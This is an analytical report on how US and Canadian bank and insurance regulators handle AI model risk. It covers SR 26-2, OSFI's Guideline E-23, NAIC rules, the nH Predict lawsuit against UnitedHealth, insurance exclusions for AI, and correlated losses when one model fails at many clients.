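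The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk from adverse consequences in general, which in 2011 included damage to the bank's reputation, to adverse financial consequences. If a customer loses a $500 tax benefit because of a model's wrong answer, the loss seems to count only if the mistake also costs the bank money.

The agencies accept that a bank may never receive the code, data or methodology underlying a vendor's product, but maintain that the principles of model risk management still apply. They describe it as sound practice to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and to monitor whether it stays accurate. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls these expectations "streamlined". The change in wording may matter in negotiations, because a bank could tell a vendor under SR 11-7 that its regulators expected it to require test results and a list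 of known limitations, but can now only point to a description of good practice in SR 26-2 that no examiner will enforce.

Even this weaker wording does not apply to foundation models. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI, saying that both are new and changing quickly, and left each bank to decide on suitable controls through its own risk management and governance. Traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI remain covered, so the guidance applies to a vendor's machine-learning scorecard but not to the retirement assistant. Canada's supervisor, by contrast, included AI in its guideline on model risk.

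Some systems contain both kinds of model. Suppose a bank uses a foundation model to read applicants' tax returns and passes the income figures to a conventional scorecard. The guidance covers the scorecard but not the foundation model. Since the quality of a model's inputs is part of its risk, a careful validator would check a sample of the income figures anyway. But if the bank used the foundation model to produce the credit score directly, the guidance would cover no part of the process, even though the bank would rely on the foundation model far more.

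In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". A request for information is a set of public questions that often comes before new guidance. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, published by the consultancy CRA on 9 July 2026, still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

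### Guidance on suppliers

A second set of guidance applies to all outside suppliers, including foundation model providers, whether or not their products count as models. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued the current version in June 2023. It covers each stage of a supplier relationship, from planning, due diligence and contract negotiation to ongoing monitoring and termination. The agencies expect banks to take more care where the risk is higher.

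The part on contract negotiation is the closest that US bank guidance comes to addressing recourse. The agencies suggest that a bank consider whether any limit on the supplier's liability is proportionate to the loss the bank might suffer if the supplier failed. In the earlier example, the cap covered only 8% of the loss. A bank that followed the guidance would have noticed the mismatch before signing. It could then have asked for a higher cap, bought insurance or used the assistant for something less risky. It could also have signed anyway, because the guidance does not set a minimum.

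In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), published in May, trade groups called the 2023 guidance a "strong foundation" and saw no need for large-scale revisions. They also noted that suppliers were gaining market power. On 11 September the three agencies, joined by the National Credit Union Administration, nevertheless proposed a replacement (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). On 13 November they extended the comment period to 16 December 2026.

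The proposal would drop material on contract negotiation. If the final version no longer mentions liability limits, a bank will lose one of its few official arguments for a higher liability cap but will still be responsible for what its suppliers do. The practical loss may be small, since the large providers' standard caps are still low more than three years after the 2023 guidance was issued. That guidance pressed banks to ask for better terms without putting any pressure on providers to agree.

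Regulators know that smaller banks struggle to negotiate. OCC (2025) asked community banks about their difficulties with contract terms and fees, and observed that consolidation among suppliers of essential services, including AI, can weaken competition. On the day of the September proposal, the agencies also issued a statement on how community banks deal with the suppliers of their core systems. This guidance addresses only banks, although US regulators have a separate power to examine some suppliers directly.

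### What examiners now use

The OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-54, on 4 November as a framework to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. A recent executive order gave the name "Super Intelligence", or SI, to what US law had called artificial intelligence, so an ordinary chatbot counts as SI. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance still covers conventional models.

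The framework has sixteen components, ranging from privacy to internal audit, and a suggested method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. By this reasoning, the retirement assistant would need tighter controls when it answers customers directly than when it drafts replies for staff to check.

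Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC thinks some existing model risk principles may also be useful for super intelligence. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to factors that include how often the system changes, whether it gives different answers to the same question, and how much it relies on third-party or continuously updated models. These features made SR 11-7 hard to apply. However, banks could adapt their checks in opposite ways. If a provider keeps changing its model, one bank might retest its assistant every week, while another might decide that full validation is pointless.

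The OCC placed the component on third parties and vendors under "assurance", alongside testing and audit. Assurance means evidence that controls keep working, so the OCC partly treats suppliers as something the bank needs evidence about. Other components also cover suppliers. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may revisit its privacy analysis when the model or provider changes, and its internal reports may cover concentrations, presumably including heavy dependence on one provider. For more consequential uses, the bank may also test how it would suspend a failing system and continue without it. This partly restores the contingency planning that disappeared with SR 11-7.

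Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An assistant that is right 999 times out of 1,000 has an excellent average, but its remaining errors may still be expensive.

None of this binds banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. Many probably will, because it describes what an examiner may ask about. Morrison Foerster also notes that the framework creates no requirements but indicates what the OCC is likely to consider.

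State-chartered banks answer to a state regulator and to either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, not to the OCC. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). In September their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect a bank's AI. Most state-chartered banks fall well below the $30 billion marker, so the playbook may be the most specific AI document their examiners have.

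### Whether the exclusion leaves a gap

Critics argue that the agencies have left banks to solve the hardest problems alone. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this complaint, especially about agents. It cites a report by MIT and Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The percentage is so high partly because few people used generative AI before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the count is not limited to banks. The agencies excluded agentic AI from their guidance, but state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction, as Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

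Supporters of the exclusion reply that a fixed framework would soon have been out of date. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* agrees and argues that banks' existing duties still apply, calling the footnote "not a reprieve". In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, also thinks examiners have usable tools without new rules.

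The claim that the old guidance did not fit is partly right, because much of SR 11-7 relied on access and control that a bank renting a foundation model doesn't have. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) found limitations in both the 2011 and the 2026 guidance, because the risks of generative and agentic AI go beyond traditional model risk. But banks had not asked regulators to abandon the old approach. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) wanted the agencies to clarify SR 11-7 but called it an "effective foundation" for managing model risk as banks adopted AI. The agencies could have kept the parts that work for any system, such as tracking overrides and testing results, and explained what a bank should do when a provider withholds what the other parts require.

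How much the exclusion matters depends on how well the general duty to avoid unsafe or unsound practices can replace specific guidance. The duty comes from statute, so regulators can enforce it, and it covers every technology. But it is too vague for a bank to work out whether to check 500 answers or 3,000, and the bank may discover that it checked too few only after customers have lost money.

Recent changes to supervision may also make regulators slower to act. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they can look, according to Sanneh's *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026). The $25 million failure in the earlier example equals 0.005% of a $500 billion bank's assets. An examiner might reasonably decide that a failure of this size does not threaten the bank, even though 40,000 customers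 received wrong advice. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

Consumer protection law covers some of what this leaves out, because it concerns harm to customers even when the bank can easily afford the loss. FINOS advises US banks to justify their testing of generative AI by that law, their duties to oversee third parties, and their boards' own commitments. A bank that follows this advice may test its assistant much as it would have under SR 11-7, but a less careful bank has more freedom to do very little testing.

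PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report from June that regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, citing six people familiar with the matter, reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (2026) that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks. Examinations are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the questions are or what happens when a bank answers them badly.

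The critics' case is strongest on information. The bank has lost an official reason to demand evidence from its AI provider, and regulators are not asking the provider for any themselves. The bank still answers to its regulator, as it did before April 2026. Its customers' legal claims and its contract with the provider have not changed either, because model risk guidance never governed them. When the agencies issue their request for information, they could usefully ask banks which documents their AI providers refuse to hand over.

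## Canada's Guideline E-23

Unlike the United States, Canada included generative AI in its guidance on model risk. *Guideline E-23*, issued by the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), applies from 1 May 2027 to Canada's banks, federally regulated insurers, trust and loan companies, and the Canadian branches of foreign banks and insurers. It does not apply to AI companies, so a bank or insurer that rents a foundation model has to obtain what it needs to comply from the provider by contract.

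OSFI released the final text of the guideline on 11 September 2025. The 2017 version covered only deposit-taking institutions (Austin and Ariganello 2026, *Client Advisory*), so the guideline is new to insurers. OSFI answered comments on its 2023 draft in an annex to *Guideline E-23*, a letter from Munipalle, one of its executive directors. Respondents had asked for three years to prepare instead of the proposed twelve months, and OSFI gave them a little under twenty months. The law firm BLG (2025) describes the guideline as one of the latest efforts by Canadian regulators to fill a gap in AI legislation.

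Quebec's financial regulator issued a similar guideline in June 2025 that took effect immediately. According to Mondaq's *model risk governance for financial institutions new guidance for a new era*, OSFI's guideline goes further on AI, and an insurer subject to both must follow the stricter standard.

### What OSFI expects

OSFI defines a model as any application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that processes input data to generate results. The 2017 definition covered only "quantitative estimates", a phrase that also made it unclear whether the old US guidance applied to chatbots. The new definition includes chatbots because text, such as a sentence in a letter, is a result. Respondents asked for a narrower definition, but OSFI deliberately kept it broad. According to Austin and Ariganello, the guideline still applies to a tool when a person checks its output. Barry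 Sookman, a technology lawyer, notes that the definition could also cover security software that an IT contractor uses to detect malicious activity on a bank's network.

An institution has to identify the models it uses, decide which carry more than negligible risk and record those in an inventory. Respondents asked whether they could treat ChatGPT as low-risk when staff used it for summaries or marketing emails. OSFI left each institution to judge the particular use. The same foundation model could therefore be rated negligible-risk for summarising minutes and high-risk for deciding claims.

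The rating measures inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls. It reflects factors such as the money at stake, the effect on customers, and the model's complexity and autonomy. Models with higher ratings get more frequent review, fuller documentation and a more senior approver. These controls continue throughout the model's lifecycle, from design, review and approval to deployment, monitoring and retirement. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, the guideline does not prohibit any type of model.

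### Outside models and Guideline B-10

OSFI expects the same of a model an institution buys as of one it builds. The institution must rate an outside model separately, because the developer's rating may not reflect the risk to the institution using the model. Respondents warned that this would be hard with "black box" models, whose workings the buyer cannot inspect, but OSFI conceded little in the replies published with Munipalle's letter.

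| Problem that respondents raised | OSFI's reply |
|---|---|
| Some vendors will not share enough documentation | No accommodation; each institution must ensure that it gets enough |
| Vendors keep their techniques and training data secret | No exception; the institution should have controls to assess whether the product responds appropriately |
| Development requirements are hard to meet for vendor models | No reduction in expectations |
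| Vendors update models before institutions can validate the changes | No grace period, but an institution may allow limited, specific uses before validation is complete |
| A vendor's product may contain another company's generative AI | No special rule; a review of the product should include models that feed into it |
| Self-learning models are always changing | The institution should set its own criteria for a material change |

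The last reply only partly fits foundation models. A self-learning model adjusts itself as it works, whereas a rented foundation model usually changes when the provider replaces it with a new version. OSFI expects institutions to track version updates and review models after modifications. An insurer could sensibly treat every new version as a material change, as long as the provider announces it.

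OSFI's separate *Third-Party Risk Management Guideline* (B-10) covers the relationship with the supplier. Under B-10, an institution remains accountable for anything it outsources. It should investigate a supplier before signing and find out which subcontractors the supplier uses. If the institution buys from an integrator, the foundation model provider counts as one of those subcontractors. For high-risk and critical arrangements, OSFI expects the contract to include performance measures, prompt notice of incidents and plans for disruption. The contract should also give both the institution and OSFI the right to evaluate the supplier's risk management or appoint an auditor to do so.

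B-10 does less to help an institution recover its losses. OSFI expects the contract to specify who is liable for losses from a security breach, set out remedies for default and require the supplier to carry appropriate insurance. Its list of provisions does not include a minimum liability cap or an indemnity for wrong outputs, so an institution could obtain every clause on the list and still face the usual liability cap.

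### An insurer's claims letters

Suppose an insurer handles 60,000 small home insurance claims a year and wants a foundation model to draft its decisions. The model reads the policy, the customer's account and the adjuster's report, then drafts a letter accepting or refusing the claim. An adjuster reads and signs each letter. The insurer rents the model directly from the provider.

| Stage | What the insurer can do itself | What only the provider has |
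|---|---|---|
| Identification | Record the tool's owner, purpose and approved uses | The exact version, and the components it depends on |
| Rating | Judge the money at stake and the effect on customers | Knowledge of failures that other customers have reported |
| Documentation | Describe its own prompts, claims files and reasons for using the tool | Training data sources, development methods and known limitations |
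| Validation | Test the tool on claims it has already settled | Evidence of how it built the model, and its internal test results |
| Approval | Weigh the findings and limit the tool's use | Answers to the questions that validation left open |
| Monitoring | Track errors and the changes that adjusters make | Advance notice of updates, and access to old versions |
| Exit | Switch to another model or to manual drafting | The retired model |

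The insurer would probably rate the tool as high-risk, because a wrong refusal could leave a family unable to repair its home. If the adjuster's signature is a control, it should not lower the inherent risk. But OSFI also considers a model's autonomy, and a tool that only drafts has little. Austin and Ariganello think human oversight may affect the rating. A cautious insurer would still rate the tool as high-risk, because adjusters might sign without properly checking the drafts.

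The insurer's first serious obstacle is documentation. OSFI expects the data behind a model to be accurate, representative, lawful and traceable to its source. The insurer can show this for its own claims files but not for the model's training data.

The insurer can still learn a lot from validation. Suppose it runs the tool on 2,000 settled claims and the tool wrongly refuses 20 of them, or 1%. OSFI had this kind of evidence in mind when it told institutions to check whether a secretive vendor's product responds appropriately. But as with the bank's retirement assistant, the insurer learns little about unusual cases missing from the sample. OSFI allows an institution to hire an outside reviewer, who would have no more access to the model than the insurer does.

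OSFI is most flexible about approval. An institution may approve a model with known weaknesses if controls compensate for them, or if the people responsible for the model justify its use. The insurer might restrict the tool to claims below $10,000, require each draft to quote the policy clause it relies on, and have a second adjuster recheck 200 drafts a month.

These checks could easily miss the effects of an update. Suppose the provider changes the model without notice, and the share of claims it wrongly refuses rises from 1% to 2%. At 5,000 claims a month, that means 50 more wrong drafts. The second adjuster would find, on average, four errors in the monthly sample instead of two. But even if nothing had changed, the sample would contain four or more errors about one month in seven, so the insurer might not suspect the model. If the provider had announced the update, the insurer could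 have rerun its test on the 2,000 settled claims. The number of errors would have risen from 20 to about 40, which would be hard to dismiss as chance.

OSFI also expects an institution to keep a retired model for a set period as a benchmark or fallback. The insurer can save its prompts, test claims and old letters, but it cannot save a model that runs on the provider's servers, so it needs another way to keep working if the provider withdraws the model. OSFI's July 2026 bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, recommends manual fallbacks and an assessment of how easily an institution could replace its AI services. For this insurer, a manual fallback means keeping enough adjusters to write 5,000 letters a month without the model.

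### If the provider refuses

Suppose the insurer asks for test results on insurance questions, a summary of the training data, and ninety days' notice of updates. The provider declines all three and sends its standard terms.

Under OSFI's Guideline B-10, an institution that has to use a supplier's standard contract, such as one from a utility or internet provider, should assess the risks, formally accept them where applicable, and consider backups and workarounds. Foundation model terms fit the same description, but the backups that work for a utility may not work for a model. An insurer notices a power failure at once and can start a generator. But a model can keep running all day while drafting incorrect refusals, and the insurer won't know to switch to a backup until someone notices the errors.

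The insurer must still validate and monitor the model under E-23, even if it accepts the contract's risks. It could test the tool on more claims, limit it to drafting acceptances or look for a more open provider. It could also run a model with published weights on its own servers, which would let it control updates and keep old versions. If none of these options reduces the risk to a level the insurer has decided to tolerate, it should not use the tool for claims.

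Even if the provider cooperated and supplied a long test report, an insurer would still need staff who could find the report's weaknesses. In its July bulletin, OSFI warned that gaps in senior managers' understanding of AI can lead them to rely too heavily on vendors' own assessments.

Buying from an integrator adds another contract. McCarthy Tétrault's *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector* gives the example of a software vendor that builds another company's language model into its product. The model may come with separate terms, and the two sets of terms together can leave the customer with important gaps in protection. For instance, the integrator might promise the customer ninety days' notice of changes when the model's provider has promised the integrator much less.

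### Bargaining power or paperwork

Barry Sookman explains that E-23 binds only financial institutions, but that they cannot comply without specific commitments from their suppliers. OSFI's influence on a foundation model provider therefore depends on the contracts institutions negotiate with it. Even OSFI's right under B-10 to evaluate a supplier's risk management comes from a clause in such a contract, which the supplier can refuse to sign. The guidelines also don't give customers a right to sue the provider when an insurer wrongly refuses their claims.

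The lawyers Austin and Ariganello advise suppliers to prepare for E-23 by identifying every model in their products and being ready to explain how they checked their training data. They also expect customers to ask suppliers to justify new models and changes to existing ones. Refusing these requests could be expensive for a supplier that sells mainly to banks and insurers, because all of its Canadian customers will need similar evidence by the same date.

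Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025) advises institutions to check their contracts and suggests that they may need to amend some long-term, higher-risk ones. It also warns that many AI vendors may not yet have the governance, validation and reporting that the guideline calls for. Institutions may then have to manage the remaining risk themselves through documented processes, close oversight and board-level accountability. An insurer, for example, could end up documenting why it accepted a risk that it was unable to investigate.

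There are early signs of both outcomes. In January 2026 Sookman wrote that E-23 was already affecting negotiations, with some institutions insisting on the right to opt out of AI features or to stop suppliers from adding new models without consent. He also found that the guideline was lengthening negotiations and delaying or even preventing the adoption of some AI products. Many suppliers had no processes or contract terms ready, and some were reluctant to commit to a particular risk framework while the frameworks kept changing. Losing a sale gives a supplier a reason to improve its terms, but institutions also miss out on products that might have been safe.

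Institutions probably have much less power over the largest model providers. OSFI's *FIFAI II* reports on an October 2025 workshop that OSFI, Canada's finance department, the Bank of Canada and the Global Risk Institute held for more than 50 people from finance, government, universities and business. Participants noted that Canadian finance relies on a few AI suppliers, that switching between them is difficult, and that most of them are outside the scope of regulation. When asked what would most strengthen resilience against third-party risks, 52% chose new legislation on AI service providers and 44% chose common testing and certification. Each participant could pick two answers, and the group was too small to represent the whole industry. But participants would have had less reason to ask for legislation if they had expected contracts to solve the problem.

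E-23 is therefore likely to give institutions bargaining power over specialist software vendors, but to produce mostly paperwork when they deal with foundation model providers. The paperwork has some value, because an insurer that has to record what it doesn't know about a model may use it more cautiously. It could help more if every Canadian bank and insurer asked for the same test report, because a provider could prepare it once and would risk losing all of those customers by refusing.

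OSFI may soon go further. In October 2026 its superintendent, Peter Routledge, said it was considering an AI "safety code" with minimum standards for financial institutions (Chouiekh, 2026, *Canada's banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks*). OSFI had not yet written a draft, but consultation could begin as early as spring. The next day, *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported OSFI's warning that the most advanced AI can amplify third-party risks. A code for financial institutions would still apply to model providers only through their contracts with those institutions, unless Canada also gave OSFI authority over the providers.

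## Insurers as users of AI models and as sellers of cover for AI failures

An AI failure can cost an insurer money in two ways. An insurer that uses a model is responsible for its wrong refusals and unfair prices, much as a bank is responsible for bad advice from its AI assistant. An insurer may also have to pay under a liability policy it sold to a bank or hospital that cannot recover its loss from the model's provider.

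### State rules on insurers' models

In the United States, the states supervise insurers. State insurance commissioners write common templates through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), and each state decides whether to adopt them. In December 2023 the NAIC issued a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted it by early 2026.

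Under the bulletin, each insurer should keep a written programme for governing and testing the AI it uses. The bulletin covers generative AI, which US bank regulators left out of their model risk guidance. An insurer that buys an AI system should check that decisions made with it meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer. Where appropriate and available, its contracts should provide audit rights or audit reports, and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. An insurer that cannot get these terms from a large provider may therefore still comply. The terms may help an insurer find out why a model failed, but they will not help it recover the cost, because the bulletin does not call for an indemnity or a minimum liability cap.

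Twelve states have been testing a set of questions about AI for examiners to ask insurers. Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues (2026) wrote in *NAIC Report* in August that the NAIC was on track to adopt the questions at its autumn meeting.

Regulators have also put pressure on vendors. NAIC (2025) describes a case in which a vendor had not supplied information that regulators needed. The regulators drafted a bulletin telling insurers they could no longer use that vendor, but never issued it because the information arrived soon afterwards.

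A December 2025 draft would have made this threat permanent by requiring vendors to register before insurers could use their models in work that directly affects consumers (NAIC, 2025). That work included claims and utilisation review, in which a health insurer checks whether treatment is necessary. In March 2026 the working group agreed to start with pricing and underwriting only (NAIC, 2026). Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reported that the group was considering industry comments that might narrow the requirements.

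The version the NAIC published for comment in July 2026 is much milder. It covers only property and casualty insurance, such as home and car policies, and registration is voluntary. Baysinger and colleagues explain that a registered vendor would confidentially describe how it governs its models, name the insurers that use them and report material changes. It would also have to answer regulators' questions by set deadlines or face consequences. Insurers would still be responsible for complying with the law. The working group heard comments on the draft on 12 August, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), and aimed to have a version ready for adoption by the autumn meeting.

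A company that sells pricing software mainly to insurers might join the registry to reassure them, but a foundation model provider has little reason to. Even if every provider registered, the first phase would not cover a model that drafts claim denials.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The most closely watched US case about AI and refused claims concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with similar patients and estimates how much care they will need after leaving hospital. The tool comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020 for over $1 billion, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

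The plaintiffs are patients, or the estates of patients, who had Medicare Advantage plans from UnitedHealth, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off nursing and rehabilitation, and that it threatened to dismiss employees who departed from the tool's estimates. Some patients paid for their own care, and others went without it and became sicker or died.

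They also allege that UnitedHealth knew the tool was inaccurate, because over 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. That figure does not show what share of all refusals were wrong, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth denies the allegations. Its Optum division, which includes naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool helps staff plan care and does not decide coverage (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

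In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims. He reasoned in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the Medicare Act displaces state law on matters that federal Medicare standards already regulate. The bad-faith claim, for example, failed because it would have required him to judge whether UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict to refuse care was reasonable, and federal rules already govern how these insurers make coverage decisions. The claims for unjust enrichment and under three states' statutes failed for similar reasons.

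Two claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that its clinical staff and physicians make decisions about care. The court does not need to apply Medicare's standards to decide whether the company kept that promise. The accuracy of nH Predict is therefore not the central question. UnitedHealth could lose even if the tool's estimates were excellent, and it could win even if they were poor, as long as physicians made the decisions. In *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026), the lawyers Chipman and Graham also treat the case as one about whether the insurer kept its contractual promises.

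In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how it paid and assessed the staff involved. The order relied partly on a 2024 US Senate report, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The Senate investigators found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The tool may have caused the increase, but so could new staff targets or policies.

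The two sides now disagree about damages. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that customers overpaid for plans that promised review by clinicians. On that theory, UnitedHealth could owe money even to customers whose claims it never refused. UnitedHealth wants to rely on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from challenging a price that a regulator has approved. On 1 September, the court allowed it to add this defence.

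The case is not close to trial. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected customers, and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota then moved one deadline and asked both sides to propose extensions to others (*Minute Entry*, 2026), so the trial may start later. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to 18 September, contains no decision on a class action.

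### What the case means for foundation models

The named defendants are UnitedHealth Group, its insurance company and naviHealth, which developed the tool and belongs to the same corporate group. If UnitedHealth pays damages, recovering them from naviHealth would only move money within the group. Patients have also sued Humana, a rival insurer that does not own naviHealth, over its alleged use of nH Predict. Humana is the only defendant named in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order*. If Humana lost, its chances of recovering anything from naviHealth would depend on their contract.

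nH Predict is a predictive model, not a foundation model. A speaker quoted in NAIC (2026) described predictive AI as scoring, ranking or flagging something, usually to support a decision within a well-defined process. An insurer can compare a predicted stay of 14 days with the time the patient actually needed. No single number can confirm that a foundation model's refusal letter was right.

The contract claim could apply to either kind of model. A health insurer that promises decisions by physicians but lets a foundation model make them would face the same argument, whoever trained the model. It might avoid the claim by changing the promise, but customers may not want a plan that openly lets software deny them care.

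The court could order UnitedHealth to produce its records on nH Predict because the group owns the model's developer. Evidence would be harder to obtain if an insurer rented a foundation model, because the plaintiffs would have to demand the training records and internal tests from a provider that is not a party to the case.

### Which policy pays for an AI error

An institution whose provider will not cover a loss may turn to its own insurance. Most policies predate generative AI and do not mention it. The law firm Fenwick says insurers historically covered AI risks implicitly. A cyber policy might pay for a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology errors policy for a software failure. As AI spread, it became less clear what these policies covered.

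The main types of policy cover different kinds of harm, and an AI error can fall between them.

| Failure | Policy most likely to respond | Why it might not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's assistant gives customers the wrong tax deadline | Professional liability, which covers losses from mistakes in a firm's services | The insurer may dispute that an automated answer is a professional service, and may not cover fines |
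| A screening assistant falsely reports that a job applicant has a fraud conviction | General liability, which usually covers defamation | The policy may exclude generative AI |
| An insurer's chatbot shows one customer another's medical records | Cyber | Nobody attacked the system, so the insurer may dispute that a security breach occurred |
| A hospital's visitor chatbot sends someone down a closed staircase, and they fall | General liability, which covers bodily injury | The policy may exclude generative AI |

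Medical malpractice insurance would normally cover harm to a patient from a treatment decision. If an AI failure stops a business from operating, cyber or property insurance may cover the lost income, according to Jones Day (2026).

### The new exclusions

In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. One, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. Personal and advertising injury usually includes defamation.

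It is unclear how many insurers will use the forms. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents, quotes a prediction that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. Insurers were still deciding in July 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A source in that article expected policyholders to influence the outcome when they renew, and thought some insurers might charge extra for the risk instead of excluding it.

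The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for any use, development or deployment of AI. Policyholder Pulse reports that it applies to professional liability policies and to policies that protect directors and people who manage pension plans. The exclusion matters more to a bank than the Verisk forms do, because general liability insurance seldom covers purely financial losses. If a human adviser gave a customer bad advice after reading an AI summary of the file, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applied to the whole claim.

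Big "I" quotes Verisk's exclusion as applying to systems that can create "content or responses". nH Predict estimates how much care a patient needs, so a policyholder could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply to a similar tool. The insurer could reply that an estimate is a response. Berkley's wording would leave much less room for this dispute.

### Dedicated AI policies

Some insurers see the exclusions as an opportunity. Armilla, a start-up that works with the Lloyd's of London insurance market, sells cover specifically for AI failures, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, also offers AI cover.

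Such a policy fills the gap only up to its limit. In the earlier example, the bank lost $25 million and recovered at most $2 million from its provider. If the bank also had a $10 million AI policy, it would still bear $13 million. After paying, an insurer can usually take over its customer's legal claim against whoever caused the loss, a right known as subrogation, but it gets only the rights the customer had. The provider has already paid the $2 million cap, so the AI insurer cannot recover any of its $10 million from the provider.

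A policy also has to define failure. Suppose the insurer tests the bank's assistant, finds that 98% of its answers are correct, and agrees to pay if accuracy falls below 95%. The wrong tax deadline might be a single error among thousands of correct answers, so the bank could lose $25 million while the assistant stayed above the threshold. A policy that pays when customers bring claims would suit the bank better, but the insurer would find it harder to price.

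A careful insurer would also want the bank to keep logs, have staff check risky answers and report any material change to the system. But if the provider updates the model without notice, the bank may be running a system that the insurer never tested, and a strict policy could let the insurer refuse a claim because the bank hadn't reported the change. Before buying cover, the bank should make sure that it only has to report changes it knows about.

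### When one model fails at many clients

Insurance works best when few customers have losses at the same time. Fires in different cities are mostly unrelated, so an insurer with thousands of customers can predict its yearly claims fairly well. But a fault in a foundation model could affect every bank that uses it.

Suppose an insurer fully covers 500 banks, each with a 4% chance per year of a $25 million failure. On average it pays $500 million a year, whether the failures are unrelated or all happen together, but it needs much more capital if they happen together. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. The table assumes that investors want a 10% annual return on that capital and ignores the insurer's other costs.

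| | Unrelated failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $500m | $500m |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | About $800m | $12.5bn |
| Capital needed beyond average claims | About $300m | $12bn |
| Annual return owed to investors | $30m | $1.2bn |
| Premium per bank | $1.06m | $3.4m |

If the failure were shared, the bank would pay more for the insurance than the $2 million a year it pays for the model. Actual failures would probably fall between these extremes, because banks write different prompts and check different amounts of output. A fault that costs one bank $25 million might cost another nothing.

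Insurers can cover some large correlated losses. A hurricane damages thousands of homes at once, and insurers pass much of that risk to reinsurers and investors. Baysinger and colleagues report that traditional reinsurance had about $650 billion of capital, while investors had put another $141 billion into catastrophe bonds and similar products as of 2025. A $12.5 billion loss is less than 2% of that total. But insurers can estimate hurricane losses from long weather records and detailed data on each property, and a storm hits one region. They have no comparable record for AI, and a faulty model could affect banks in Toronto and Tokyo on the same day.

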